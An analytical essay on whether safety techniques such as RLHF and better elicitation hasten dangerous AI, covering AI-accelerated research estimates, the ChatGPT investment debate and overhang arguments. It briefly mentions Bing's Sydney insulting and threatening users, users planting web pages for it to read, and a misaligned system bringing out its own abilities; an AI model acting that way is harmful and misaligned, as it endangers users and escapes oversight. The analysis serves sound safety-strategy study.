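Since 2023, usefulness has led to danger more directly, because companies now use their own models to do AI research and build the discoveries into the next models. A base model with excellent latent coding skill contributes little to this work if nobody can get it to run an experiment, notice a crash and try again. A method that makes the skill dependable can therefore help raise the raw competence of later models.

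In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often the agents succeeded, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

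*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The most important result for the raw-competence argument concerns pretraining, which gives models most of their broad abilities. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A useful agent therefore seems already to have helped raise raw competence.

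METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for an effect on the overall pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

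Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

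Taken at face value, the central estimates describe a large effect. At 1.9 times the old rate, each year brings an extra 0.9 years' worth of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds more than eight months of progress a year. Christiano's guess of a few days is much smaller, though it covered only one person's work up to 2020 and not everything that goes into an AI agent.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit the view that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including the most recent of these models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. An unusually large pretraining run could produce such a jump without help from AI agents.

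### Usefulness from competence or from elicitation

None of these figures separates elicited ability from new ability. OpenAI's agents may have succeeded more often because of better base models, longer reinforcement learning, or better prompts and tools. As The Rundown AI notes, researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The benchmark scores that METR used combine the effects of pretraining and post-training, and Bot Mutiny points out that the assessment gives no figures for each stage of training. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot work out the split.

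The figures are good evidence that capable AI systems speed up AI research, but not that elicitation research is responsible, which gives the defender a strong reply. If the agents of 2026 are useful mainly because they have far more raw competence than the models of 2023, then raw competence is driving further gains in competence, and work on usability contributes little. In ordinary work at an AI company, the base model and the post-training change together, but an experiment could separate their effects. It would give two groups of researchers agents built from the same base model, one with the latest post-training and the other with light post-training and good prompts, and compare how fast their research goes.

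Still, competence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention takes up a researcher's time, so a technique that only made agents more dependable would speed up research even if the agents could do nothing new.

### How much a gain in usability would speed up progress

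Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of how research labour turns into progress. It measures a system's capabilities by effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × multiplier for better algorithms.

Because training compute and the multiplier are multiplied together, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth, the multiplier must grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate while training compute grows as before. If the multiplier used to supply two-thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

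Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

If only labour changes, it has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

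Cotra concludes that AI must already be speeding up researchers enormously. But the same model implies that a small gain in labour produces an even smaller gain in progress. If one technique made research labour 10% more productive, algorithms would improve about 5% faster, since √1.1 is about 1.05. If algorithms supply half of all growth, overall progress would be about 2.4% faster, a gain of roughly nine days a year. This partly supports the premise that the effect is small, at least for a single technique. However, the gain recurs every year that people use the technique, and ten such techniques together would add more than three months a year.

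Bottlenecks could make the effect smaller. Comments on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR point out that if half of the work is not coding, and nobody can speed it up or skip it, even instant coding can only double the output. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. He also attributes some of the recent speed-up to AI progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort. Lorica, however, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

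A defender might say that the feedback becomes dangerous only when AI can do AI research without people. METR (2026) criticised similar reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked a possible substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also add to the threat. A model can also pose little risk itself while speeding the development of a dangerous one. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

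A research agent that lacked either competence or usability would contribute almost nothing, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them by percentages. A more useful measure of safety research's effect is how much later usable agents would have arrived without it. Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF anyway is persuasive here, because Google researchers had instruction-tuned FLAN before OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, and companies now have strong commercial reasons to make their agents dependable.

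But the effect depends heavily on the size of the head start. Suppose safety researchers find a method six months early, and research agents cannot work without it. At the pace METR estimated, those six months of AI assistance would add about four months of progress. If companies were a week away from finding the same method, it would add about five days. The premise that the effect is small is therefore plausible for methods that companies were about to develop anyway, but much less so for a method that safety researchers find early and that AI research comes to depend on.

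## The argument that usability drives investment and racing

The usability view holds that a technique can bring danger closer even if it makes the model no more capable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that practical alignment work is "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI systems more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. He compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, reasoning that if bombs went off at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. His other example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions.

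Nielsen did not conclude that alignment researchers should stop, since nobody can build safe systems without such work. But *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) again argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

The argument has four links:

1. A technique makes a model usable for something people want.
2. Because the model is usable, people adopt it and pay for it.
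3. Sales and publicity draw money and competitors into the field.
4. The money and competition bring dangerous systems sooner, and companies take less care in building them.

Each link in the argument needs its own evidence. To show that a technique makes a model usable, researchers can compare the same model with and without it, as OpenAI did when its contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. To show that usability leads to sales, they need to know what was holding customers back, which could have been the price, the model's lack of skill or how few people had heard of it. The claim about investment needs an estimate of what investors would have spent otherwise, because the sums companies announce include money they had already planned to spend. The last link needs evidence on how much faster AI progresses with more money, and on whether companies cut back on safety when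 rivals appear.

For the effect on speed, the links multiply:

weeks of acceleration = money the product attracts × the technique's share of the product's success × the fraction of that money that would not have come anyway × weeks gained per dollar.

Suppose a product attracts $10 billion in investment, a safety technique accounts for half of the product's success, and other people's work would have supplied half of the technique's contribution anyway. The technique is then responsible for $2.5 billion, so crediting it with the full $10 billion would overstate its effect fourfold.

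### What OpenAI changed to make ChatGPT

Both sides discuss ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, more than any other case. At first sight it fits the usability view well, because its success did not depend on a leap in ability. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI explains that the team fine-tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT, using a similar method. They added some conversational data, which helped a great deal, and adjusted the training a little. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work, says that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capabilities, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, similarly told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT was fundamentally the same technology as the models OpenAI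 sold through its API, with RLHF as perhaps a small difference.

However, RLHF was only one of several changes that made ChatGPT usable. ChatGPT was also trained on conversations, and it ran on an ordinary web page, so people could try it without writing a program. OpenAI made it free during a research preview. Its underlying model was also better than the GPT-3 that most people remembered.

The timing is evidence against giving RLHF or instruction tuning all the credit for the boom. OpenAI made instruction-following models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and nothing like the boom occurred for the next ten months. Those customers were mostly software developers. Instruction following therefore seems not to have been enough to set off the boom, though it may have been necessary. A free chat page running the original GPT-3 would probably not have kept its visitors, because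 the model might answer a request for a story with three more requests for stories.

Early users disagreed about what had improved in ChatGPT. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, and found its dialogue unimpressive. This user found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, but admitted that poor prompting might explain the difference. Another noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer. An informal experiment suggested that it could take in about 8,000 tokens of text at once, and RLHF does not increase how much text a model can take in.

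The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Its analysts could not recall any consumer internet application growing faster. About 13 million people visited each day that month, more than twice as many as in December. Since the product was free, its first effect on investment must have come through publicity rather than sales.

### The $10 billion estimate

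In early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He based this mainly on the race between Google and Microsoft and on OpenAI's higher valuation, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka showed how he could reach the figure:

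- He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally.
- Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, he thought, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. Products therefore account for a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT needs to explain only 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion. Habryka found this easy to believe of the biggest AI product in years.

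When the UBS figures appeared, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

Christiano's first objection was that such estimates would together add up to far more than 100%. He said one could tell a similar story about the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), Google's decision not to scale up its models early, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, or the release of GPT-3, and give each a huge share of the credit.

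He later withdrew part of this objection. When independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add, rather than the sizes of their effects. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion would typically move the total by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, because many of their effects cancel out. So investment could have many $10 billion causes even if it varies by only $100 billion.

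Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four large companies each spent an extra $50 billion in a year, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Habryka had calculated the $10 billion as a share of the total, so a smaller total would reduce the $10 billion but not the share.

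Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted $10 billion as a plausible increase in investment, which is 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) forward by one to two weeks, and that an increase in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, including effects other than investment, he guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's separate estimate of a few days covers only his own work from 2017 to 2020, not the release.

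The two men therefore agreed on how much money ChatGPT attracted but disagreed about how much that money sped up AI development. Habryka thought it was much more likely than ordinary AI investment to go to companies trying to build general intelligence, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars of ordinary investment. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies.

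If progress speeds up in proportion to investment, a 2% increase for one year advances progress by about one week (2% of 52 weeks). But Christiano elsewhere guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed progress by only about 3%, because they get in one another's way and because computing power matters too. If the same holds for money, the gain is about two days.

| How the $10 billion counts | Effective increase in investment | Gain if progress is proportional | Gain if 10% more input gives 3% more speed |
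|---|---|---|---|
| Like any other AI investment | 2–5% | 1–2.6 weeks | 0.3–0.8 weeks |
| Each dollar counts 3–5 times | 6–25% | 3–13 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

The top right-hand entry matches Christiano's guess of less than a week for an increase in a single year. Habryka's multiplier raises it to between one and four weeks, still well short of 8 to 16 weeks. He can reach that range only if progress responds almost in proportion to money, the extra money keeps coming for several years, or racing has a large effect.

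The multiplier depends on where the money went. Habryka had long guessed that a dollar spent on applying AI does a tenth as much to hasten general intelligence as a dollar spent on pursuing it directly. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment is spent on direct pursuit, the average dollar has a weight of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If half of the money that ChatGPT attracted went to direct pursuit, its average weight is 0.55 per dollar, nearly three times as high. If only a fifth did, and the rest went to companies building products on top of other people's models, the weight is 0.28 and the multiplier is about 1.5. Habryka called his tenfold ratio a random guess, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

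### Whether instruction tuning alone would have been enough

These figures describe ChatGPT, and blaming RLHF for them requires knowing how the product would have done without it. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained the model to imitate good conversations. On that view, RLHF deserves little of the credit or blame.

Habryka disagreed. He expected that writing enough good conversations to imitate would take much more work than comparing responses, and would give less control over what the model should avoid saying. He said offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that their biggest problem was that their underlying models were much weaker.

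OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, which seemed to allow a direct comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference. OpenAI's experiments on InstructGPT had suggested the same.

But such comparisons usually test ordinary requests, and a company deciding whether to launch a product also worries about the worst thing the product might say. One commenter suggested that RLHF may do little to improve good responses and much more to prevent bad ones. Another, Gwern Branwen, pointed out that a small difference in average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it.

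In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which the next best alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot he called economically unviable.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Branwen's account of the training was a guess. Sydney also repeated itself a great deal. Text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither had RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have used poor training data. Habryka agreed this was plausible but offered to bet that more imitation training would not fix the problem. Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, and users exploited this by publishing pages for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed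 that Sydney ran on GPT-4, a different base model from ChatGPT's. "Unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot running and at first dealt with the problem by limiting conversation length.

Schulman later took a position between the two. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, reports that repeated rounds of fine-tuning on examples could have come close to ChatGPT, but that a single round on human-written data could not. If so, RLHF may have made a presentable version cheaper and quicker to build, but it did not make the product possible. That is a smaller contribution than Habryka's estimate of half, unless the public would have ignored a slightly worse chatbot or OpenAI would have been afraid to release one.

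### Whether others would have built RLHF anyway

Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, the safety researchers who developed it hastened AI only if nobody else would have had it ready in time. Christiano thought others would have. He said that Schulman's team, which specialised in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good without any encouragement from alignment researchers.

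Habryka gave two reasons for doubt. Schulman cared about safety, so he might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka also said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He recalled that before ChatGPT, people had defended RLHF by arguing that it would have little commercial effect, because companies would already have been working on it if it were worth a lot of money.

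His claim about other laboratories was not quite right, because DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But this helps Christiano's case less than it appears to, because one of Sparrow's authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind. The method was spreading through people who had worked on it at OpenAI, so Sparrow is poor evidence that DeepMind would have invented it on its own.

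In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one critic objected to the appeal to replaceability. The critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and was harmful if they would not have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the critic's reasoning, he argued, scaling up language models would also make no difference, since someone would have done it eventually. He added that if the work did cause harm, one would still have to weigh that against the benefits.

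The reply is correct, but "sooner" applies to the harms as well as the benefits. For Christiano's work to have been a net benefit, RLHF's head start must have helped research and then run out before it affected the market. He believed it did, because his group's early work let researchers begin on harder problems before RLHF mattered commercially. Suppose safety researchers had the method working on language models in 2019, and companies would have had it by late 2022 without them. Research then gained three years, and ChatGPT would have arrived on schedule. If companies would have needed until late 2023, research gained four years, but the market also gained one. The dispute depends on when companies would have developed RLHF on their own, and the evidence about other laboratories does not settle that.

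The replaceability argument also applies to the release of ChatGPT. Christiano thought the release had so much impact because the public underestimated language models, and that the public would have corrected this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this account, the launch brought public excitement forward by at most about 15 weeks, so its effect on investment should be measured by how many dollars it moved forward and by how long, rather than by counting the $10 billion as new money. However, OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. The argument therefore reduces the estimated effect of launching ChatGPT when OpenAI did, but does not establish what would have happened if RLHF had not existed.

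### InstructGPT and the race

Dan Hendrycks, who had urged safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, made the charge against InstructGPT most directly. He argued that an alignment team's work on it had been instrumental in bringing about ChatGPT far earlier than would otherwise have happened. ChatGPT was making Google much more competitive in AI and sending many billions of dollars to companies trying to build general intelligence. He concluded that the alignment team had decisively hastened the arrival of existential risks.

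Hendrycks acknowledged that safer systems are easier to sell, so even work that improves only safety could bring danger sooner, but he considered this effect very small next to that of working on capabilities directly. He said that objecting to every such effect would rule out too much, since even talking about existential risk draws attention to AI. He treated InstructGPT differently because he counted following clear instructions and being helpful as general capabilities. Part of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about classification. But his claim that InstructGPT made ChatGPT arrive sooner is causal, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how the improvement is classified.

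Christiano answered that the excitement came from how OpenAI released ChatGPT, letting anyone in the world use it at the company's expense. He said Anthropic had trained an extremely similar chatbot long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He wanted critics to object to laboratories creating hype to gain an advantage, not to safety research that makes products more viable. He argued that discouraging such research would slow progress very little and greatly reduce safety.

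The example of Anthropic shows that a company could have the technique without starting a race, so a usable model is not enough to cause one. But the technique still contributes to racing, even if more of the blame falls on the company that releases the product. A safety researcher who publishes a method cannot decide how companies will release products that use it, and the better the method works, the more a company gains from a wide release. Predicting a technique's effects therefore requires considering the least restrained company that will use it.

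More generally, Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or under four days per year. That is less than a third of the speedup he expected from a similar number of extra people working on capabilities.

This estimate is an average, so individual projects may differ greatly from it. If a hundred safety projects together add 1%, one of them might add nearly all of it. One participant argued that safety researchers are unusually likely to have important new ideas about how to design AI systems, and gave RLHF as an example. Christiano thought that clever ideas had mattered less than spending money on larger models. In his view, people concerned with safety had sped up AI mostly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3 sooner. They did that deliberately, not as a side effect of safety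 research. This is a defense of RLHF, but it also means that the safety community's total effect on AI progress may be much larger than 1%.

Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about the additional competitors ChatGPT had brought in. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the independent laboratories that had been leading. He also expected governments to find AI much harder to regulate with two such large companies committed to it. Another commenter expected the opposite, because large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. A sudden wave of disruptive products might also make the public more willing to support regulation. An estimate measured in weeks leaves out all of these effects. A race that brought dangerous systems only two weeks sooner could still do great harm if companies dropped a year of safety testing to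 compete.

### What happened after 2023

Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT, announcing a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merging its two main AI research groups in April. Google already had chatbots before ChatGPT, as the TwinMind summary notes, but it had designed them to play characters for fun rather than to do work such as reorganising code. It lacked a reason to release a chatbot more than the ability to build one. This fits Hendrycks's claim that ChatGPT made Google more competitive and Christiano's claim that the release mattered more than the technique.

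ChatGPT was expensive even before its launch. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reports that Sam Altman built it with billions from Microsoft. Investment has grown far beyond the sums of 2023. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. That round was six and a half times the $10 billion that Habryka and Christiano had argued about.

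Anthropic's accounts became public when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. The same quarter of 2025 had brought in $1.4 billion, and the second quarter of 2026 $11.6 billion. The company had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

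These accounts are good evidence that usable models sell and that sales pay for more AI development. Revenue covered about 97% of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses for the quarter. Investors' money has paid for less so far, although it has helped the company make enormous commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

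The filing is also relevant to racing. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to automate AI research, and that it will slow the development of the most powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. Some of this is routine, since companies selling shares have to disclose their risks. Still, Christiano had praised Anthropic for keeping quiet about its chatbot, and that restraint did not last once other companies had shown how large the market was.

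None of this shows whether ChatGPT's release gained one week or sixteen. If Anthropic's whole history had run 13 weeks later, which is within Habryka's range, its third-quarter revenue would have been $11.6 billion, the figure it reached in the second quarter. If everything had run one week later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $16.5 billion, given growth of 47% over the quarter. Observers would have described an extraordinary boom in either case, with no other history to compare it with.

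The totals are even less informative about RLHF. Since 2022, companies have trained much larger base models, bought better chips, added long runs of reinforcement learning on checkable answers and turned chatbots into agents that write software. Customers pay for the combination, so no one can divide the revenue between competence and usability, just as no one can divide a research agent's output that way.

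A company could estimate how much of a product's success currently comes from RLHF by offering similar customers two versions of one base model, one with RLHF and one with only instruction tuning, and comparing how much they use and pay for each. This test would not show how soon another team would have developed RLHF if OpenAI's safety researchers had not worked on it.

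## Whether leaving abilities unused lowers risk

If useful models draw money and competitors into AI, leaving some of their abilities unused might seem safer. The main argument against this is that the abilities still exist, and people could quickly start using them once they learned how. This stock of unused ability is called an overhang.

Christiano used this argument in early 2023 to defend his work on RLHF. He thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate language models for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

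He made a similar point about money. Companies that expect little from AI spend little on it, so they can spend far more when they change their minds. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. Several companies could afford to follow a $1 billion training run with one ten times as large, but a tenfold increase from $10 billion would cost $100 billion. This part of the argument is somewhat weaker now because companies such as Anthropic have already committed to enormous spending.

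### Early years for late years

Christiano guessed that making AI look one year more advanced today would bring powerful AI only about half a year closer. Progress also depends on other things that take time, such as building chips, training researchers and raising investment. By this estimate, if AI reaches some level of ability today instead of next year, the world has one year less before that level but about half a year more between it and powerful AI.

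That is a good trade if the later time is worth enough. If each early year lost gives back g years later, and a late year is worth w early ones, the net gain is

g × w − 1.

If g is 0.5, w must be 2 for early elicitation to break even. In a July 2023 post on sharing information about language models, Christiano again guessed 0.5 for g, now for improvements in agents, and was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put w at about 2, and often much higher, for technical safety research, because researchers learn more from systems that are close to dangerous. He put it higher still for policy, because governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do.

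The value of g cannot be high for every kind of progress. If all progress happened a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner and none of that time would be regained later. Christiano thought g was highest in neglected areas. Companies were then investing billions in larger models, and if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a small increase in that spending could suddenly improve AI a great deal. He thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it looked.

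He also welcomed better agents because they worked through steps a person could read, and because they would let people reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models. Habryka objected that companies would instead train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which would make them much harder to check. Companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so this benefit is less certain than it seemed in 2023. Closing an overhang through other kinds of elicitation would also not necessarily bring the same benefit.

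### Two paths with the same raw competence

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose raw competence starts at zero and grows by 10 points a year, and that

usable ability = f × raw competence.

People notice AI and begin to prepare seriously when usable ability reaches 30. AI becomes dangerous when usable ability reaches 60. On the early path, f is 90% throughout. On the late path, f is 40% until year 8, when someone finds the missing methods and f jumps to 90%.

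On the early path, usable ability reaches 30 after 3.3 years and 60 after 6.7. On the late path, it reaches 30 after 7.5 years, then jumps from 32 to 72 in year 8. The late path delays the dangerous level of 60 by 1.3 years, but it cuts the warning time between 30 and 60 from 3.3 years to six months. It also skips the levels just below 60, where researchers could have studied a nearly dangerous system.

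If a year after the warning is worth w years before it, the early path is worth 3.3 + 3.3w and the late path 7.5 + 0.5w, so the early path is better when w is above about 1.5. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Early path: years before + after warning | Late path: years before + after warning | Early path is safer if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 + 3.3 | 7.5 + 0.5 | above 1.5 |
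| Someone finds the methods in year 5 | 3.3 + 3.3 | 5.0 + 1.7 | above 1 |
| The late jump reaches only 60% | 3.3 + 3.3 | 7.5 + 2.5 | above 5 |
| Raw competence grows 50% faster after the warning | 3.3 + 2.2 | 7.5 + 0.5 | above 2.4 |
| AI systems can use 90% of their raw competence without human help | 3.3 + 3.3 | 6.7 + 0 | above 1 |
| Testers can bring out 90% from the start | 3.3 + 3.3 | 3.3 + 4.7 | never |

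With w at 2, Christiano's guess, the early path is safer in three of the six cases. If the gap closes in year 5, the danger arrives on the same date either way, and the delay only keeps people from learning about the abilities sooner. The same is true if a misaligned system can bring out its own abilities, the possibility that most worries people who hold the raw-competence view. Leaving abilities unused looks better if the gap never fully closes, or if useful products make raw competence grow faster. If w is below 1, because a warning sets off a race instead of preparation, the late path is safer in every case.

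### How quickly people close the gap

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-documented example of an overhang in language models. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3. Companies began to train models to reason in steps only after the technique became widely known. Conjecture believed this delay had slowed progress drastically, and objected that closing an overhang is itself a way of discovering capabilities faster.

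Christiano replied that several people had found the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. He thought the technique spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. He believed the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. He also asked what significant gain had come from training models to reason this way, since ChatGPT did not depend on it.

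OpenAI's o1 provided such a gain in September 2024, about four years after those first discoveries. This history partly supports each side. Secrecy did not hold the technique back, but a large gap persisted for years, and it closed partly because companies found a way to train models on the technique.

DeepSeek released R1, with its parameters and an account of its training, in January 2025, four months after o1 had shown what was possible. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open models caught up through better pretraining as well as better elicitation, so this lag is only indirect evidence about how methods spread. Still, it suggests that withholding a method gains little time once a successful product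 has shown that it works, though withholding one that nobody else has noticed could gain much more.

The history of other technologies gives less reason to expect a sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and rapid growth then restored the old trend. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as the Second World War began. Engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft, and after someone put one in a car in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

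AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and that suppliers make less progress when they lose a major customer. These explanations apply better to a government pause on AI than to an undiscovered prompt. Using a better prompt on an existing model doesn't require rebuilding an industry, so an elicitation gap could close much faster than the graphs suggest.

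### What the extra time is worth

The most direct objection is that time has value regardless of what people know. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the overhang argument gives more weight to a second-order effect, the faster rebound, than to the first-order effect of the delay itself. This can be right, but it needs evidence that the rebound is large.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a reason to doubt that late years are worth more. Some safety research has to happen in sequence, because one idea must mature before anyone can have the next. If that research needs 25 years and powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing AI forward by two years makes success impossible, even if doing so also provides hundreds of researcher-years of other safety work. For this kind of research, w is 1, and early elicitation is the worse choice whenever g is below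 1. Christiano expects most of the valuable work to come from studying nearly dangerous systems, and much of their disagreement is about which kind of research is scarce.

Early products may also speed up later progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that better AI helps a company attract researchers, collect data from users and interest more people in the field. A company that loses a year may therefore never fully catch up, which is a reason to delay. These effects correspond to the faster growth of raw competence in the table. They have probably become stronger now that sales pay for much of the leading companies' spending and AI agents do part of their research.

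A commenter from AI Impacts reported preliminary work on whether a large advance in a technology slows later advances, as a high g would require. The data showed no such slowing, but the commenter warned that the dataset was small and the analysis was not rigorous.

Conjecture argued that small early gains compound into large later ones. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a critic replied that this does not follow even if progress is exponential. If ability doubles every year, a technique that raises it by 10% brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, even though the absolute gain in ability keeps growing. To bring later milestones forward by more than that, the technique would have to raise the growth rate and not just the level of ability.

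The argument also assumes that people will become more careful once they see what AI can do. Soares doubted that anyone had a workable plan for that moment and preferred to set hard limits on capabilities in advance. Conjecture replied to Christiano that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably led some people to push capabilities harder. The evidence since then is mixed. ChatGPT drew attention to AI's dangers but also set off a race. Alarm has led more readily to proposals, such as OpenAI's for common limits, than to delays, so a w of 2 is far from certain.

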